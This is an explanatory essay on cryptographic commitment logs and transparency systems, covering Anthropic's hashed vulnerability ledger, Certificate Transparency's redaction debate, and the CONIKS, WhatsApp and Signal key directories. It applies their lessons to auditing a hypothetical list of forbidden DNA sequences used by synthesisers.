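Anthropic runs a large public log of commitments to dangerous information. Its Claude models search widely used open-source software for security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit if they learned of them before the software's maintainers had fixed them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities but could describe very few, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them. For some of the others, they published SHA-3 hashes of the reports and attack programs and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the maintainers. They acknowledged that the files "could be empty", since the hashes prove nothing about their contents.

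Carlini and colleagues write that they rely on pre-image resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to its file. That helps keep outsiders from reading the reports. To stop Anthropic from swapping one report for another, the function also has to resist collisions, because Anthropic chooses both files. The election prediction depended on this distinction, but it makes no practical difference here because finding a collision in their 224-bit hashes would take around 2^112 attempts.

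The ledger that followed in May is more systematic. Anthropic (2026) lists 7,349 entries as of 2 November 2026 and counts 5,087 vulnerabilities that it has reported to the maintainers of 680 projects. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the finding's format down to the byte, as a structured text file with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. The fields include the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and the hash of a program that demonstrates it.

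Anthropic reveals each finding in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic has told the maintainer | Hash and commitment date |
| After it has sent the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of flaw and an identifier, which links to the file behind the hash |

At the last stage, anyone can download the file, hash it and compare the result with the ledger. If an outside security firm has since changed its severity rating, Anthropic shows the new rating beside the one in the original file. Readers can see how the assessment changed, which would also be useful in a log of safety approvals.

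Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. If it retracts a finding, or edits the details and so creates a new hash, it marks the old entry as withdrawn. An entry withdrawn before the reveal shows only its hash and date. This is sensible for software flaws, because many withdrawn findings are duplicates or mistakes. But in a log of approvals it would allow selective opening, because the authority could withdraw an embarrassing list and never have to show it.

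Outsiders have already used the ledger to check on Anthropic. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security firm VulnCheck about three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the company's 90-day deadline and still unrevealed. Garrity also noticed that the one numbered vulnerability in the April report, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was missing, though Anthropic's November list includes it. The deadline is less firm than the hashes, since Garrity found several different waiting periods and exceptions in the company's policy, and a version of Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. An authority could avoid such confusion by logging the opening date along with the commitment.

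Anthropic's list of fields does not include a salt. Most findings probably don't need one, because a guesser would have to reproduce paragraphs of technical description word for word. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, and a finding with little text would be easier to guess. Its identifier offers limited protection, because the eight letters and digits at the end allow at most 2.8 × 10^12 combinations, which a graphics card could test in under five minutes. The guesser would still need the exact times in the file. A list of forbidden sequences contains no prose and perhaps no timestamps, so an authority that copied Anthropic's format without adding a salt would expose its list to the half-hour search described above.

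The dates are weaker evidence. In May, Anthropic presented the ledger as a way to prove when it had committed to a finding. By November, it was warning that the commitment date "comes from our records" and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore be sure only that a hash existed by the time someone outside Anthropic saw it.

Anthropic mentions no independent body that keeps copies. It publishes a checksum of the whole data set with every update, but because it issues both the data and the checksum, only a person who saved an earlier version could show that an entry had changed. The day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the dashboard's headline figures on a public security mailing list, including the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed by then. A reader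 could use that message to detect a later change to the total, but not to any particular hash.

### Keeping the hashes somewhere else

One way to get an independent date is to place each hash in a record that no single organisation controls. IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft by an individual contributor, proposes using the Bitcoin blockchain. The authority would receive a small proof file that anyone could check without contacting the service that made it. The proof shows that the hash existed by a certain date, but not that the authority had no other hashes in reserve.

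Sigsum, a free software project, offers a public log for signed hashes. Certificate Transparency's logs hold whole certificates, but a Sigsum entry contains only a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash that identifies the signer's key, and a 64-byte signature. The designers left out documents and detailed metadata to keep the log easy to run and limit how much junk people can add. Independent witnesses countersign the log's root after checking that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. According to Sigsum, outsiders can find out which checksums a key has signed and be confident that everyone sees the same ones.

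Anthropic could submit its hashes to a log of this kind and use its own website only for the details it reveals later. Outsiders would then have a date that did not come from Anthropic's records, and could detect the removal of an entry without having saved a copy themselves. The DNA authority could do the same with its lists, but would have to salt them first, because a Sigsum checksum protects guessable contents no better than any other hash.

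Of the five checks an outsider might want to make, a commitment alone supports only integrity, and only if someone other than the authority preserves the commitment. It cannot establish completeness, compliance or adequacy. It helps an inspector check correspondence, but the synthesiser needs the salt as well as the list to compute the matching value. The synthesiser's maker can keep both in the same tamper-resistant chip, because a thief who has extracted the list no longer needs the salt.

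## How Certificate Transparency exposed hostnames, and why redaction was not adopted

A log of bare commitments hides almost everything about an approval, whereas Certificate Transparency started by publishing whole certificates. In 2016 and 2017, companies and certification authorities tried to get part of each entry hidden, but failed. Their opponents' objections apply to any log that omits information.

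A certificate has to contain the name of the machine it identifies, because the browser compares that name with the address the user asked for. If a company runs a payroll system at payroll.example.com, the certificate contains that full name, called a hostname. Many companies buy certificates from a public authority even for machines that outsiders cannot reach, because if they set up a private authority, they would have to install its key on every device that connects, including those of contractors. Before issuing a certificate, the public authority sends the log a precertificate, a draft with the same contents, and the log operator publishes it. Chrome began to require logging for all new certificates in April 2018.

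The parts of a hostname separated by dots are called labels, and they often reveal what a machine does. "Autodiscover" suggests a Microsoft mail server, and "staging" suggests unfinished software. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) reports that, of all the valid hostnames in certificates logged by 26 April 2018, 8.2 million contained the label "cpanel" and 158,000 contained "admin". Labels such as "cpanel" indicate a management interface, which could attract someone trying to guess passwords.

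### Who watches for new names

Scheitle and colleagues also tested whether anyone was using the logs to find targets. In April 2018 they created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. They ran the name server themselves, so they could see when anyone looked up a name. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after logging, and nine of the names received their first web connection within about two hours. Some watchers, such as a division of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus that deals in online threat information, probably had innocent reasons. But one machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports, the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts connections.

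*Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, 2022) did this on a larger scale, using a system that obtained certificates for domains that had not existed before and recorded the traffic that followed. According to the paper's *Artifact Appendix*, the system received more than 1.5 million requests from 31,898 addresses. The researchers grouped the addresses by the files each requested and identified 105 malicious campaigns. Decoys measure how much attention a new name attracts, but not how many real systems attackers break into as a result. *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent* (Roberts and Levin, 2019) instead measured how often real names leak information and across how many domains.

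A log can expose names that are not in it. Scheitle and colleagues took labels that were common under a particular ending, such as .tech, and attached them to other registered domains with the same ending. They looked up the 210.7 million names this produced, then repeated the lookups with random labels to rule out servers that answer any query. This left 18.8 million names that existed, of which 17.7 million were missing from a large public database. A log of approvals could also reveal information it does not contain. If past entries showed that the authority always revised its list of forbidden sequences a week after a certain committee met, an evader could predict the next revision from the committee's calendar.

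Readable hostnames also help people find fraudulent sites. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 hostnames that appeared to imitate five well-known services. One was paypal.com-account-security.money, where the registered domain is com-account-security.money and "paypal" is a label its owner put in front. If the owner had been able to redact that label, nothing in the log would have connected the site with PayPal.

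### Five ways to hide a label

Redaction here means logging a certificate with one or more labels of its hostname hidden. A question mark stood for each hidden label, so topsecret.example.com would appear as ?.example.com.

Companies can already keep a hostname out of the log by using a wildcard certificate. A certificate for *.example.com is valid for topsecret.example.com and every other name at that level, so "topsecret" does not appear in the log. But the asterisk covers only the leftmost label, and the rules for Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, forbid wildcards. Wildcards can also weaken security, because if a company copies one certificate and its secret key to hundreds of servers, a thief who breaks into any of them can impersonate all the others.

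In January 2017, Rob Stradling of the certification authority Comodo and Eran Messeri of Google described two further methods in a draft extension to Certificate Transparency. One uses a name-constrained intermediate authority, which can issue certificates only for names within a company's domain, say example.com. The log contains the intermediate authority's own certificate, which is marked to show that the certificates it issues need not be logged. Outsiders therefore cannot use the log to read or count the company's hostnames. However, if someone steals the intermediate authority's key and issues false certificates for example.com, the company will not find them in the log either.

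The other method replaces each private label with a hash:

```
logged label = "?" ‖ Base32(index ‖ H(keyid length ‖ keyid ‖ label length ‖ label))
```

The keyid identifies the certificate's public key, index identifies the hash function the authority used, and Base32 turns the result into letters and digits. The finished certificate contains both the real name and the redacted one. A browser hashes the real label, checks that the hash matches the redacted label, and removes the real name to reconstruct the entry that the log operator signed. The owner of example.com can hash the labels it knows to see which of them the entry matches, but anyone else can do the same because the keyid is public. Stradling and Messeri warned that a predictable label would get only "a thin layer of obfuscation".

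They were unsure whether owners' ability to recognise their labels was worth this exposure. They also noted a proposal from Andrew Ayer, a participant in the redaction debate, to add a random salt to the hash. The authority would include the salt in the certificate but leave it out of the log entry. This would stop outsiders from testing their guesses, but an owner who found an unfamiliar entry would also be unable to test guesses without the certificate.

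*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) describes a full scheme based on commitments. The owner of example.com commits to the label "secret" with a random value r, and sends the label, r and the commitment C to the certification authority. The authority checks C and passes only C and "example.com" to the log. It puts the label and r in the certificate, so each visitor's browser can open C and confirm that the log entry belongs to the site. Because C is binding, a dishonest authority cannot reuse the entry for a certificate with a different name.

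A company that wants to detect false certificates under this scheme has to tell its monitor how many private subdomains to expect. If it has registered 12 and the log shows 13, something is wrong. A list of the company's own commitments would work better, since any other commitment under its domain must have come from someone else. Both methods depend on a complete inventory, which can be hard to keep in a large company because the team that watches the log may not know what another team has ordered.

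| Method | Log entry for topsecret.example.com | Can outsiders guess the label? | Can the owner recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard | *.example.com | No | No, because it covers every name at that level |
| Name-constrained intermediate | One entry for the intermediate authority | No | No, because the certificate has no entry |
| Hashed label | A hash and example.com | Yes, if it is predictable | Yes, if the owner knows the label |
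| Salted hash | A hash and example.com | No | Only with the certificate |
| Commitment | A commitment and example.com | No | Only with its own records or the certificate |

### The redaction debate

The main argument took place before most of these designs were published. Symantec, then a large certification authority, had repeatedly issued certificates improperly, so Google had announced that Chrome would require it to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. Some of Symantec's customers wanted to keep their internal names private. Ryan Sleevi worked on Certificate Transparency for Chromium, the project behind Chrome. On 31 March, in *Policy Discussion*, a thread on a mailing list about Chrome's logging rules, he asked how much redaction Chrome should accept (Sleevi, 2016).

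Sleevi's first option was to allow no redaction. The second was to allow any amount, which Sleevi immediately ruled out because an authority could then log "*.?.com", from which monitors would learn nothing. The third required at least one visible label in front of the registered domain, allowing ?.secret.example.com but not ?.example.com. This was because one team might run www.example.com and another mail.example.com. If the first team saw ?.example.com in the log, it could not tell whether the certificate was a false one for its own site or a genuine one for the mail server.

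Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency standard, suggested a fourth option, letting domain owners decide. An owner who thought an entry hid too much could ask for the certificate to be revoked. Sleevi objected that revocation does not work in practice, because most software does not check for it reliably. Ayer suggested that authorities should redact a name only if the domain's owner had opted in through a record in the domain name system. Sleevi liked this idea because it would prevent authorities from pushing customers into redaction by default. But the owner could change the record at any time, so an outsider who checked it months later could not be sure whether the owner had opted in when the authority issued the certificate.

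Sanjay Modi and Michael Klieman of Symantec said their customers used the same public authority for internal and external sites, and most of the names these customers wanted to hide had the form secret.example.com. Sleevi's third option would have forced them to rename parts of their networks. Peter Bowen argued on principle that owners should not have to reveal more about their domains to get security. The domain name system lets them avoid publishing a list of their names, and some might leave internal traffic unencrypted rather than publish one. Bowen added that the public learns no more from *.example.com than from ?.example.com, and that *.example.com is worse for the company's own security.

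Jacob Hoffman-Andrews said that Let's Encrypt would not use redaction even if the standard allowed it. He argued that redaction would give companies privacy and certification authorities a product to sell, but would leave the public with a more complicated system that was harder to enforce. With wildcard certificates, the company that wants secrecy bears the security risk itself. Matt Palmer called the benefit of redaction minuscule compared with the added complexity. Eric Mill, who worked for the US government but was speaking personally, expected many IT departments to hide every name they could as soon as they learned of the option, and then forget about it.

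Klieman replied that redaction affected only the organisations that chose it, because only a site's owner can monitor its domain. Sleevi disagreed: "Anyone can monitor a domain; only a site owner can determine misissuance." A researcher who sees a certificate for www.example.com from an unfamiliar authority can warn the company, but can do little with an entry for ?.example.com, which might be a test server.

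On 26 April, Sleevi described a problem that the Chromium team had been unable to solve, and called it "recourse". Suppose someone buys the domain example.com and finds several certificates for ?.example.com that the previous owner ordered. The buyer needs to know which names they cover, but the authority that issued them may have gone out of business or lost the originals. If domain owners could demand the full certificates, an attacker who briefly took over a company's website could pose as the owner and request every hidden name to map the company's internal network. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but might shut out a genuine owner.

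In November 2017, Kirk Hall tried to revive redaction on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, in a thread called *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*. Hall said that work on it had stopped because of the recourse problem, and that Entrust, Secom, Comodo and other certification authorities would ask the IETF, the internet's main standards body, to resume it. Hall's new examples were cameras, cars and other connected devices, whose certificates could reveal the devices' locations or how many a manufacturer had shipped. To deal with recourse, an authority would check that an inquirer controlled the domain, notify the customer who had ordered the certificate, and settle any dispute between the two.

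Mill gave three objections. Redaction would make browsers, monitors and authorities' systems more complex and more prone to bugs. It would hide too much from the public, especially if companies redacted by default. Domain owners could also lose track of certificates for their own names after a sale or merger, or because a large organisation was badly coordinated. Mill added that two US government departments planning a new public authority had agreed that they did not need redaction.

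Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, which summarizes both sides of the debate, explains the flaw in a procedure like Hall's. If the customer who ordered a certificate can veto its disclosure, an attacker who has obtained a false certificate can block disclosure to the real owner. If the customer has no veto, an impostor can use the procedure to uncover secrets. Supporters of redaction said it would hide only a few labels, so monitors could still detect nearly all the technical violations they could already see. Opponents replied that monitors had caught some authorities accepting hostnames with spaces or invalid characters, and that redaction would have hidden those mistakes.

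Mozilla also notes that anyone who receives a full certificate can submit it to a log, which permanently defeats the redaction. This had already happened to some redacted certificates. It adds that hiding labels would not protect a company that planned to launch a product under a new domain, because the domain itself would stay visible.

The draft extension to Certificate Transparency expired in July 2017 and has no formal standing. Mozilla records that version 2.0 of the standard dropped both label redaction and the name-constrained method while still a draft, and the published version has neither. A browser that follows the standard uses the full hostname when it reconstructs the log entry, so a redacted entry doesn't match and the browser treats the certificate as unlogged. Companies can still use wildcards, or a private authority, whose certificates browsers exempt from their logging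 rules. On computers they manage, they can also turn off Chrome's logging requirement for chosen domains or authorities.

### What a victim has to recognise

Certificates are well suited to public monitoring because each one names the party that a false certificate would harm. If the log hides the registered domain, as in "*.?.com", the victim has no reason to examine the entry. If it hides only a label, the owner of example.com can see that somebody obtained a certificate within its domain, but needs good records or the original certificate to tell whether anything is wrong. Even when the full name is visible, a false certificate may go unnoticed. Many owners rely on third-party monitors, and Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) note that Certificate Transparency does nothing to ensure that these monitors behave correctly.

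If an official deletes a dangerous entry from a list of forbidden DNA sequences, everyone who might catch the resulting disease is at risk. The list doesn't identify any of them, so none could recognise the deletion as a threat to them in particular.

Exemptions are more like certificates. Suppose a laboratory needs an exemption to order a forbidden sequence, and the log entry for each exemption names the laboratory's university but hides the sequence. If a criminal obtained an exemption in the university's name, the university's biosafety officer could see that nobody there had asked for it. The officer would then want to know what the criminal could order. This brings back the recourse problem, because someone impersonating the officer could ask the same question.

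The people who report hazards could monitor the list itself, much as domain owners monitor certificate logs. Suppose a virologist reports a dangerous sequence, and the authority builds its list as a hash tree with a separately salted commitment for each sequence. Whenever the authority logs a new list, it sends the virologist the salt for that one sequence and a proof that the commitment is in the tree. If the authority has dropped the sequence, it cannot supply the proof, and the virologist can raise the alarm. The virologist learns little from this, having supplied the sequence. This would not protect sequences that the authority's own staff had added, or those whose reporters had died or lost interest. It also would not reveal hazards that nobody had reported.

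The log could also show which machines a list applies to, which earlier list it replaces, and how many sequences the authority has added or removed. If an entry showed that list 42 replaces list 41 and removes one sequence, a parliamentary committee could ask about that specific removal. But an evader could also learn from the entry that a sequence the machines refused last week might now get through.

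In one respect, redaction is harder to justify for a safety specification than for a hostname. The companies that wanted hostnames redacted would have borne much of the risk of false certificates themselves, and they still did not get redaction. With a safety specification, the request for secrecy comes from the authority that the log is supposed to hold to account. On the other hand, refusing redaction did companies fairly little harm, because they could use wildcards instead and many hostnames leak out in other ways. An authority with a list of dangerous sequences has no such alternative. It could still adopt the default that Sleevi favoured for hostnames, with every field visible unless a published rule allows the authority to hide it. Synthesisers could enforce part of that rule by rejecting any list whose log entry lacked a required field.

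## Key directories that hide their entries: CONIKS, WhatsApp and iMessage

Browser makers had insisted that certificate logs publish every name, but messaging companies could not do the same because the names in their logs are people's usernames and phone numbers. They hide the entries instead, and each user's phone checks that user's entry.

An encrypted messaging app creates two linked keys on each phone. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the phone's owner, but only the private key, which never leaves the phone, can decrypt it. When Bob first writes to Alice, his app asks the company's server for her public key. If the server returns a false one, whoever made it can read Bob's message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on without Bob or Alice noticing. A hacker, a dishonest employee or a government that pressures the company could arrange this.

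Users can protect themselves by comparing codes derived from their keys. WhatsApp's code has 60 digits. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2023), points out that a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who would have to compare codes, and that people's keys change whenever they change phones.

A public log of every user's keys would expose false ones, but it would also reveal who uses the service. Hashing the phone numbers would not hide them, because one graphics card can hash every ten-digit number in about a second.

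### How CONIKS works

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a directory that people can query one name at a time without learning who else is in it. The company that runs the service, called the provider, keeps the entries in a hash tree. It signs the root at regular intervals, called epochs, and includes the hash of the previous signed root each time. If the provider shows two people different directories, it has to keep their histories separate permanently, or auditors who compare roots will catch it.

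The provider finds the place for Bob's entry with a verifiable random function (VRF), which only the holder of a secret key can compute. The outputs look random, but the holder can prove to anyone with the matching public key that an output is correct. CONIKS needs only a slightly weaker function, whose outputs must be unpredictable but need not look random, and hashes the result. In simplified form:

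```
position = H(VRF(name))
leaf     = H(position ‖ depth ‖ commit(name ‖ public keys))
```

The commitment stops someone who knows Bob's position from testing whether a particular key is his. When Alice looks Bob up, the provider opens only the commitment in his leaf.

Melara and colleagues also describe a stricter setting in which Bob encrypts the keys in his entry and gives the secret only to contacts he chooses. Everyone else can still confirm that they all see the same entry, but cannot read the keys. A confidential approval needs much the same arrangement, with the synthesisers as the chosen contacts.

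### A directory with three users

Real positions are 256 bits long, but three bits are enough to show how the tree works. Suppose the VRF puts Alice at 000, Bob at 011 and Carol at 110. Each bit gives a direction, 0 for left and 1 for right, and a leaf sits as high in the tree as it can without sharing its branch:

```
                     root = H(n ‖ c)
                  0 /               \ 1
           n = H(a ‖ b)           c = Carol (110)
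         00 /        \ 01
 a = Alice (000)    b = Bob (011)
```

When Alice wants to write to Bob, the provider sends her Bob's position with a proof that the VRF produced it, his public key with the random value that opens the commitment, and the hashes a and c. Alice's app computes b from Bob's details, then n, then the root, and compares this root with the signed one. Alice learns nothing about Carol from the hash c. In a directory of four billion people, the path has about 32 steps instead of two.

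Next Alice looks for Dave, who has no account. The VRF gives Dave the position 101. The provider sends the hash n and the contents of Carol's leaf, which are her position, the leaf's depth and the unopened commitment. Alice's app recomputes the root, and it matches. Carol's leaf sits directly below the root, so no other registered user has a position that begins with 1. If Dave had registered, the provider would have had to move Carol's leaf down a level to make room for his. If a branch has no users, the provider shows a node marked as empty.

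Alice has learned that something occupies position 110. If positions were ordinary hashes of names, she could hash a list of likely names until one matched. With a VRF, she has to ask the provider about each name, and the provider can limit her queries. The provider can also add dummy entries that look like real ones, so outsiders learn only an upper limit on the number of users.

### Why each name must have only one position

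If the provider could assign Bob either position 011 or position 101, it could put his real key at 011 and a false key at 101, show the first to Bob and the second to Alice, and prove both entries against the same signed root. Bob would see the right key whenever he checked, and auditors comparing roots would find nothing wrong. The function that assigns positions must therefore have exactly one provable output for each name.

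This rules out some common signature schemes. A provider could sign the name and hash the signature, which anyone with its public key can check, but only if each name has one valid signature. In Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, the signer picks a random number each time, so one name has a vast number of valid signatures and therefore of positions. Some versions derive that number from a fixed formula, but outsiders cannot tell whether the signer has followed it. Melara and colleagues consider both signature schemes that allow only one valid signature, such as RSA with fixed padding, and a purpose-built function.

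Conversely, a provider that chose its VRF key maliciously might be able to give two names the same position. To guard against this, CONIKS commits to the name as well as the keys, so the provider can open the leaf for only one of the two names.

Allowing only one position per name would also stop an approval authority from logging both a strict and a lenient list for the same synthesiser. If the VRF took the model number as input, each model would have one position, and each signed root would commit the authority to one list for that model.

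### Who notices a false key

The provider can still put a false key in Bob's proper place, so Bob's app has to check for one. In every epoch, it looks up Bob's name, compares the logged key with the one on his phone, and alerts him to a change he did not make. Apps do not monitor other people's entries, because they may not have enough information to tell a false key from a legitimate one created on a new phone.

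By default, the provider replaces a user's key when the user reports a lost phone. It could therefore enter a false key for Bob and claim that he asked for it, and Bob would know this was untrue but be unable to prove it. Users can instead choose a strict rule under which the old key must sign the new one. Other people's apps will then reject a new key without this signature, but users who lose their old key cannot recover their username.

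In both cases, Bob needs to be able to warn people through a channel that the provider does not control. Melara and colleagues assume that he has one and that the provider cares about its reputation. CONIKS would expose a provider willing to attack its users openly, but would not deter it.

"CONIKS: Bringing Key Transparency to End Users" estimates the bandwidth needed for a provider with about four billion users and hourly epochs, where 1% of users change or add keys each day. A phone would download about 17.6 kB a day to check its owner's entry, and 2.5 kB a day for each provider it audited. In a test of a prototype on an ordinary server, with 10 million users in the directory, recomputing the tree after 1,000 insertions took 2.6 seconds on average. For an authority that signed a few hundred approvals a year, the bandwidth and computation would be negligible.

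New users don't want to wait an hour for the next epoch before they can send a message, so the provider gives them a signed promise to include their key. Their app later checks that the provider kept the promise. An approval authority could issue a similar promise when it has to block a newly discovered hazard at once. Synthesisers would accept the list with the promise attached, and stop accepting it if the entry had not appeared by the next epoch.

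### Stating exactly what leaks

Chase and colleagues designed SEEMless, a 2019 successor to CONIKS that defines its privacy more exactly. Its leakage function lists everything that a given party may learn beyond the answer to a question. To prove that nothing else leaks, a cryptographer shows that a program given only the answers and the listed facts could produce fake messages that nobody can tell from the real ones, which means an observer can learn nothing more from the real messages.

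Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Parakeet*, a design from 2023, extended this work to a service the size of WhatsApp. Their leakage list for the underlying tree is short:

| What the provider does | What an observer learns besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Publishes the first directory | The number of entries |
| Adds entries | The number before and after, and the arrival time of any new entry that the observer had already asked about |
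| Shows that an entry exists | The number of entries, and when the provider added this one |
| Shows that an entry does not exist | The number of entries |
| Marks old entries for deletion, or deletes them | When the provider had added them, and the number of entries before and after |

The second row matters most to someone who is being watched. Suppose a stalker looks up Dave before he has an account. The proof that Dave is absent reveals his position, 101. The provider publishes a record of every update for auditors to check. When position 101 appears in one, the stalker knows that Dave has just joined.

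Key changes can leak in the same way. Parakeet stores Alice's first key under the label "Alice|1". When she replaces it, the provider adds two entries, "Alice|2" for the new key and "Alice|1|stale" to retire the old one. To convince Bob that her first key is still current, the provider has to show that the "stale" entry is absent, which reveals where that entry would go. Bob can then watch that position to find out when Alice changes her key. Meta's claim that WhatsApp's audit records do not reveal any user's patterns of behaviour is true for a stranger who has only the records, but too strong for someone who has already looked the user up.

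An approval authority could use the same method. It would publish a list of what each kind of reader can learn from its log, rather than promise that the log reveals nothing sensitive, and specialists could argue over each item. In a list of forbidden sequences, for example, the time an entry was added might be harmless for an old hazard but very revealing for one that scientists had discovered the week before.

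### Storage, deletion and leaked keys

SEEMless keeps enough data to reconstruct the directory as it was in any past epoch. Malvai and colleagues estimated that WhatsApp, with two billion monthly users and about 10 million new keys a day, would need roughly 27 terabytes to store this data in the first year. Parakeet instead writes the epoch number into each leaf. If Alice joined in epoch 1 and Bob in epoch 2, anyone holding the latest tree can remove Bob's leaf to recover the epoch 1 tree. This cuts storage up to tenfold.

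Malvai and colleagues also propose a way to delete old entries, partly because privacy law may entitle users to have their data erased. Without safeguards, a dishonest provider could abuse deletion. If Alice is on her twentieth key and rarely opens the app, the provider could delete the entry that retired her tenth key, hand out that key as if it were current, and then delete it too before she returned. To prevent this, the provider first marks old entries and then waits before removing them, and Alice's app has to check her history during the wait.

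A log of approvals should not adopt this method. Investigators need old approvals after an accident, and there are few enough to keep for ever. The method is also safe only if somebody reliably checks each entry during the wait.

Theft of the VRF key is another long-term risk. A thief could compute the position of every possible phone number, look for those positions in the public update records, and learn who had joined and when. The commitments would still hide users' public keys, and the thief could not forge entries, because the VRF key protects only privacy.

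A leaked VRF key is hard to replace because every entry's position depends on it. Under a new key, Alice might move from 000 to 010 and Bob from 011 to 100. To an auditor, who sees no names, it would look as if the provider had deleted the whole directory and filled it with unrelated entries, which auditors are meant to prevent. The provider would have to prove, for billions of entries, that each new position belongs to the same name as an old one, without revealing the name. It could instead freeze the old directory and start another, but it might insert false keys during the move, so every user would have to check both directories. Neither method would protect old records that people had already copied. An approval authority with a few hundred entries could manage the proofs more easily, but it could not protect copied records either.

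### The systems in use

WhatsApp introduced its directory in April 2023, using designs from CONIKS, SEEMless and Parakeet. It handles tens of thousands of key changes a minute, which it publishes in batches called epochs. When a user opens a contact's security code page, the app checks that contact's key against the directory. If someone deletes an account, WhatsApp removes the public keys, but the log permanently shows that some key existed. WhatsApp publishes a proof with each update so that anyone can confirm that the update only added entries.

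Since September 2024, Cloudflare has checked these proofs as an independent auditor. In *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, Meunier and Galicer explain that WhatsApp sends Cloudflare the number of each new epoch and the old and new roots. Cloudflare makes sure it signs only one root for each epoch and checks that the new tree correctly extends the old one. It sees hashes, not phone numbers or public keys, so it cannot tell whether the key in Alice's entry is really hers.

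Cloudflare's documentation for the service, *Key Transparency Auditor*, gives the rules for accepting an epoch. Epoch numbers must rise by one each time, no root may appear twice, and the operator cannot resubmit an epoch. Cloudflare signs each root on arrival and verifies the tree later, because verification takes much more computing. The signature therefore proves only which root WhatsApp submitted and when, and users have to check the later result to learn whether the tree is sound. Anyone can repeat both checks with Plexi, a free program from Cloudflare.

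An operator can also ask Cloudflare to mark a log as disabled if its data has been lost or corrupted. That is reasonable for a messaging company with billions of entries, but an approval authority could hide past approvals by falsely declaring its log corrupted and starting a new one. An approval log's rules should require the authority to carry every old entry into the new log and let outsiders check that it has done so.

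Messenger, also owned by Meta, followed in November 2025 with the same software and auditor. According to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), each device has its own key, so a user may have several that change often. The service publishes a new epoch with hundreds of thousands of new keys about every two minutes, and the directory already contains billions. Users can automatically check their contacts' keys in one-on-one chats.

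Apple has offered a similar feature for iMessage, Contact Key Verification, since December 2023. Users have to turn it on. Their devices then check that Apple's log lists only keys they recognise, and the app warns them if a check fails. Two people can also compare codes directly.

Signal began offering automatic key checks in August 2026. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes how Signal hides phone numbers and usernames with a VRF, and the values attached to them with a keyed hash. The app regularly checks its owner's entry, but checks a contact's only when the user asks. If Bob checks the key of his contact Alice, he should repeat the check from time to time, because an attacker could insert a false key for her, use it, and restore the real one before her app next checked. If Bob later finds a different key from the one he received, he has to ask Alice whether she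 changed it.

The outside auditors are Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits (2026) says that the app also requires a signature from an auditor that Signal runs itself. The firm is not paid for the work, and it wrote its auditing software from scratch, so a bug in Signal's version would not automatically affect both. The app accepts a directory if all three auditors have endorsed it within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore show some users a different directory for up to a week before their apps began to warn them. A synthesiser with the same allowance could run for a week on a list that no auditor had seen.

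The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* notes that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal, and calls Trail of Bits' involvement a good answer to worries about relying on one company. That answer applies only to Signal's users. WhatsApp publishes proofs that anyone else can audit, but its users depend on someone volunteering to do it.

Signal's warnings are also ambiguous. The app tells the user that automatic verification is "currently unavailable" both when it finds an unexpected key and when it cannot verify the log. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists innocent reasons why a contact's key may not be verifiable, such as a new phone number or a device set to the wrong time, and adds that a missing check mark does not indicate a compromised chat. Users can still compare codes by hand, but a synthesiser has no such fallback, so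 its maker would have to decide whether a failed check should stop the machine. Stopping is safer, but any fault in the log could then halt work in every laboratory at once.

### Who would own an approval?

Messaging directories depend on the owner of each entry to detect a false key. Alice's phone holds her correct key, her app automatically checks it against the log, and she has a strong reason to complain if the two differ. Auditors cannot take her place because, as Yen points out, a fake change to her entry looks legitimate to an auditor as long as the attacker records it correctly.

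Suppose the DNA authority runs a directory with one entry per synthesiser model, and each entry contains a commitment to the current list. Every machine looks up its model before it starts and confirms that it holds the logged list. An inspector who looks up the same model gets the same commitment. This would catch an authority that sent one laboratory a different list from everyone else. But a machine can only check the entry against the list it received, whereas Bob's phone created the key it is checking. If the authority deletes a dangerous sequence and logs the shorter list, every machine will find that its list matches.

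The developer of the specification is the closest equivalent to Bob. If independent biologists drafted the list and the authority only signed it, they could compare their draft with the logged commitment, provided the authority gave them the salt. They would catch an official who had removed a sequence before signing. In the DNA example, however, the authority writes the list itself, so its own staff would be checking their employer. An AI company that drafted the specification for its own product would be more independent of the authority, but although it would protest if the authority added a restriction, it might say nothing if the authority removed one.

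The device operator, such as a laboratory that owns a synthesiser, has a similar bias, because only wrongly refused orders harm it. It is also one of the parties the list is meant to restrain, so it may have no right to read the list. The operator can help by letting inspectors query the machine, but the comparison with the log should run automatically so that it doesn't depend on the laboratory's goodwill.

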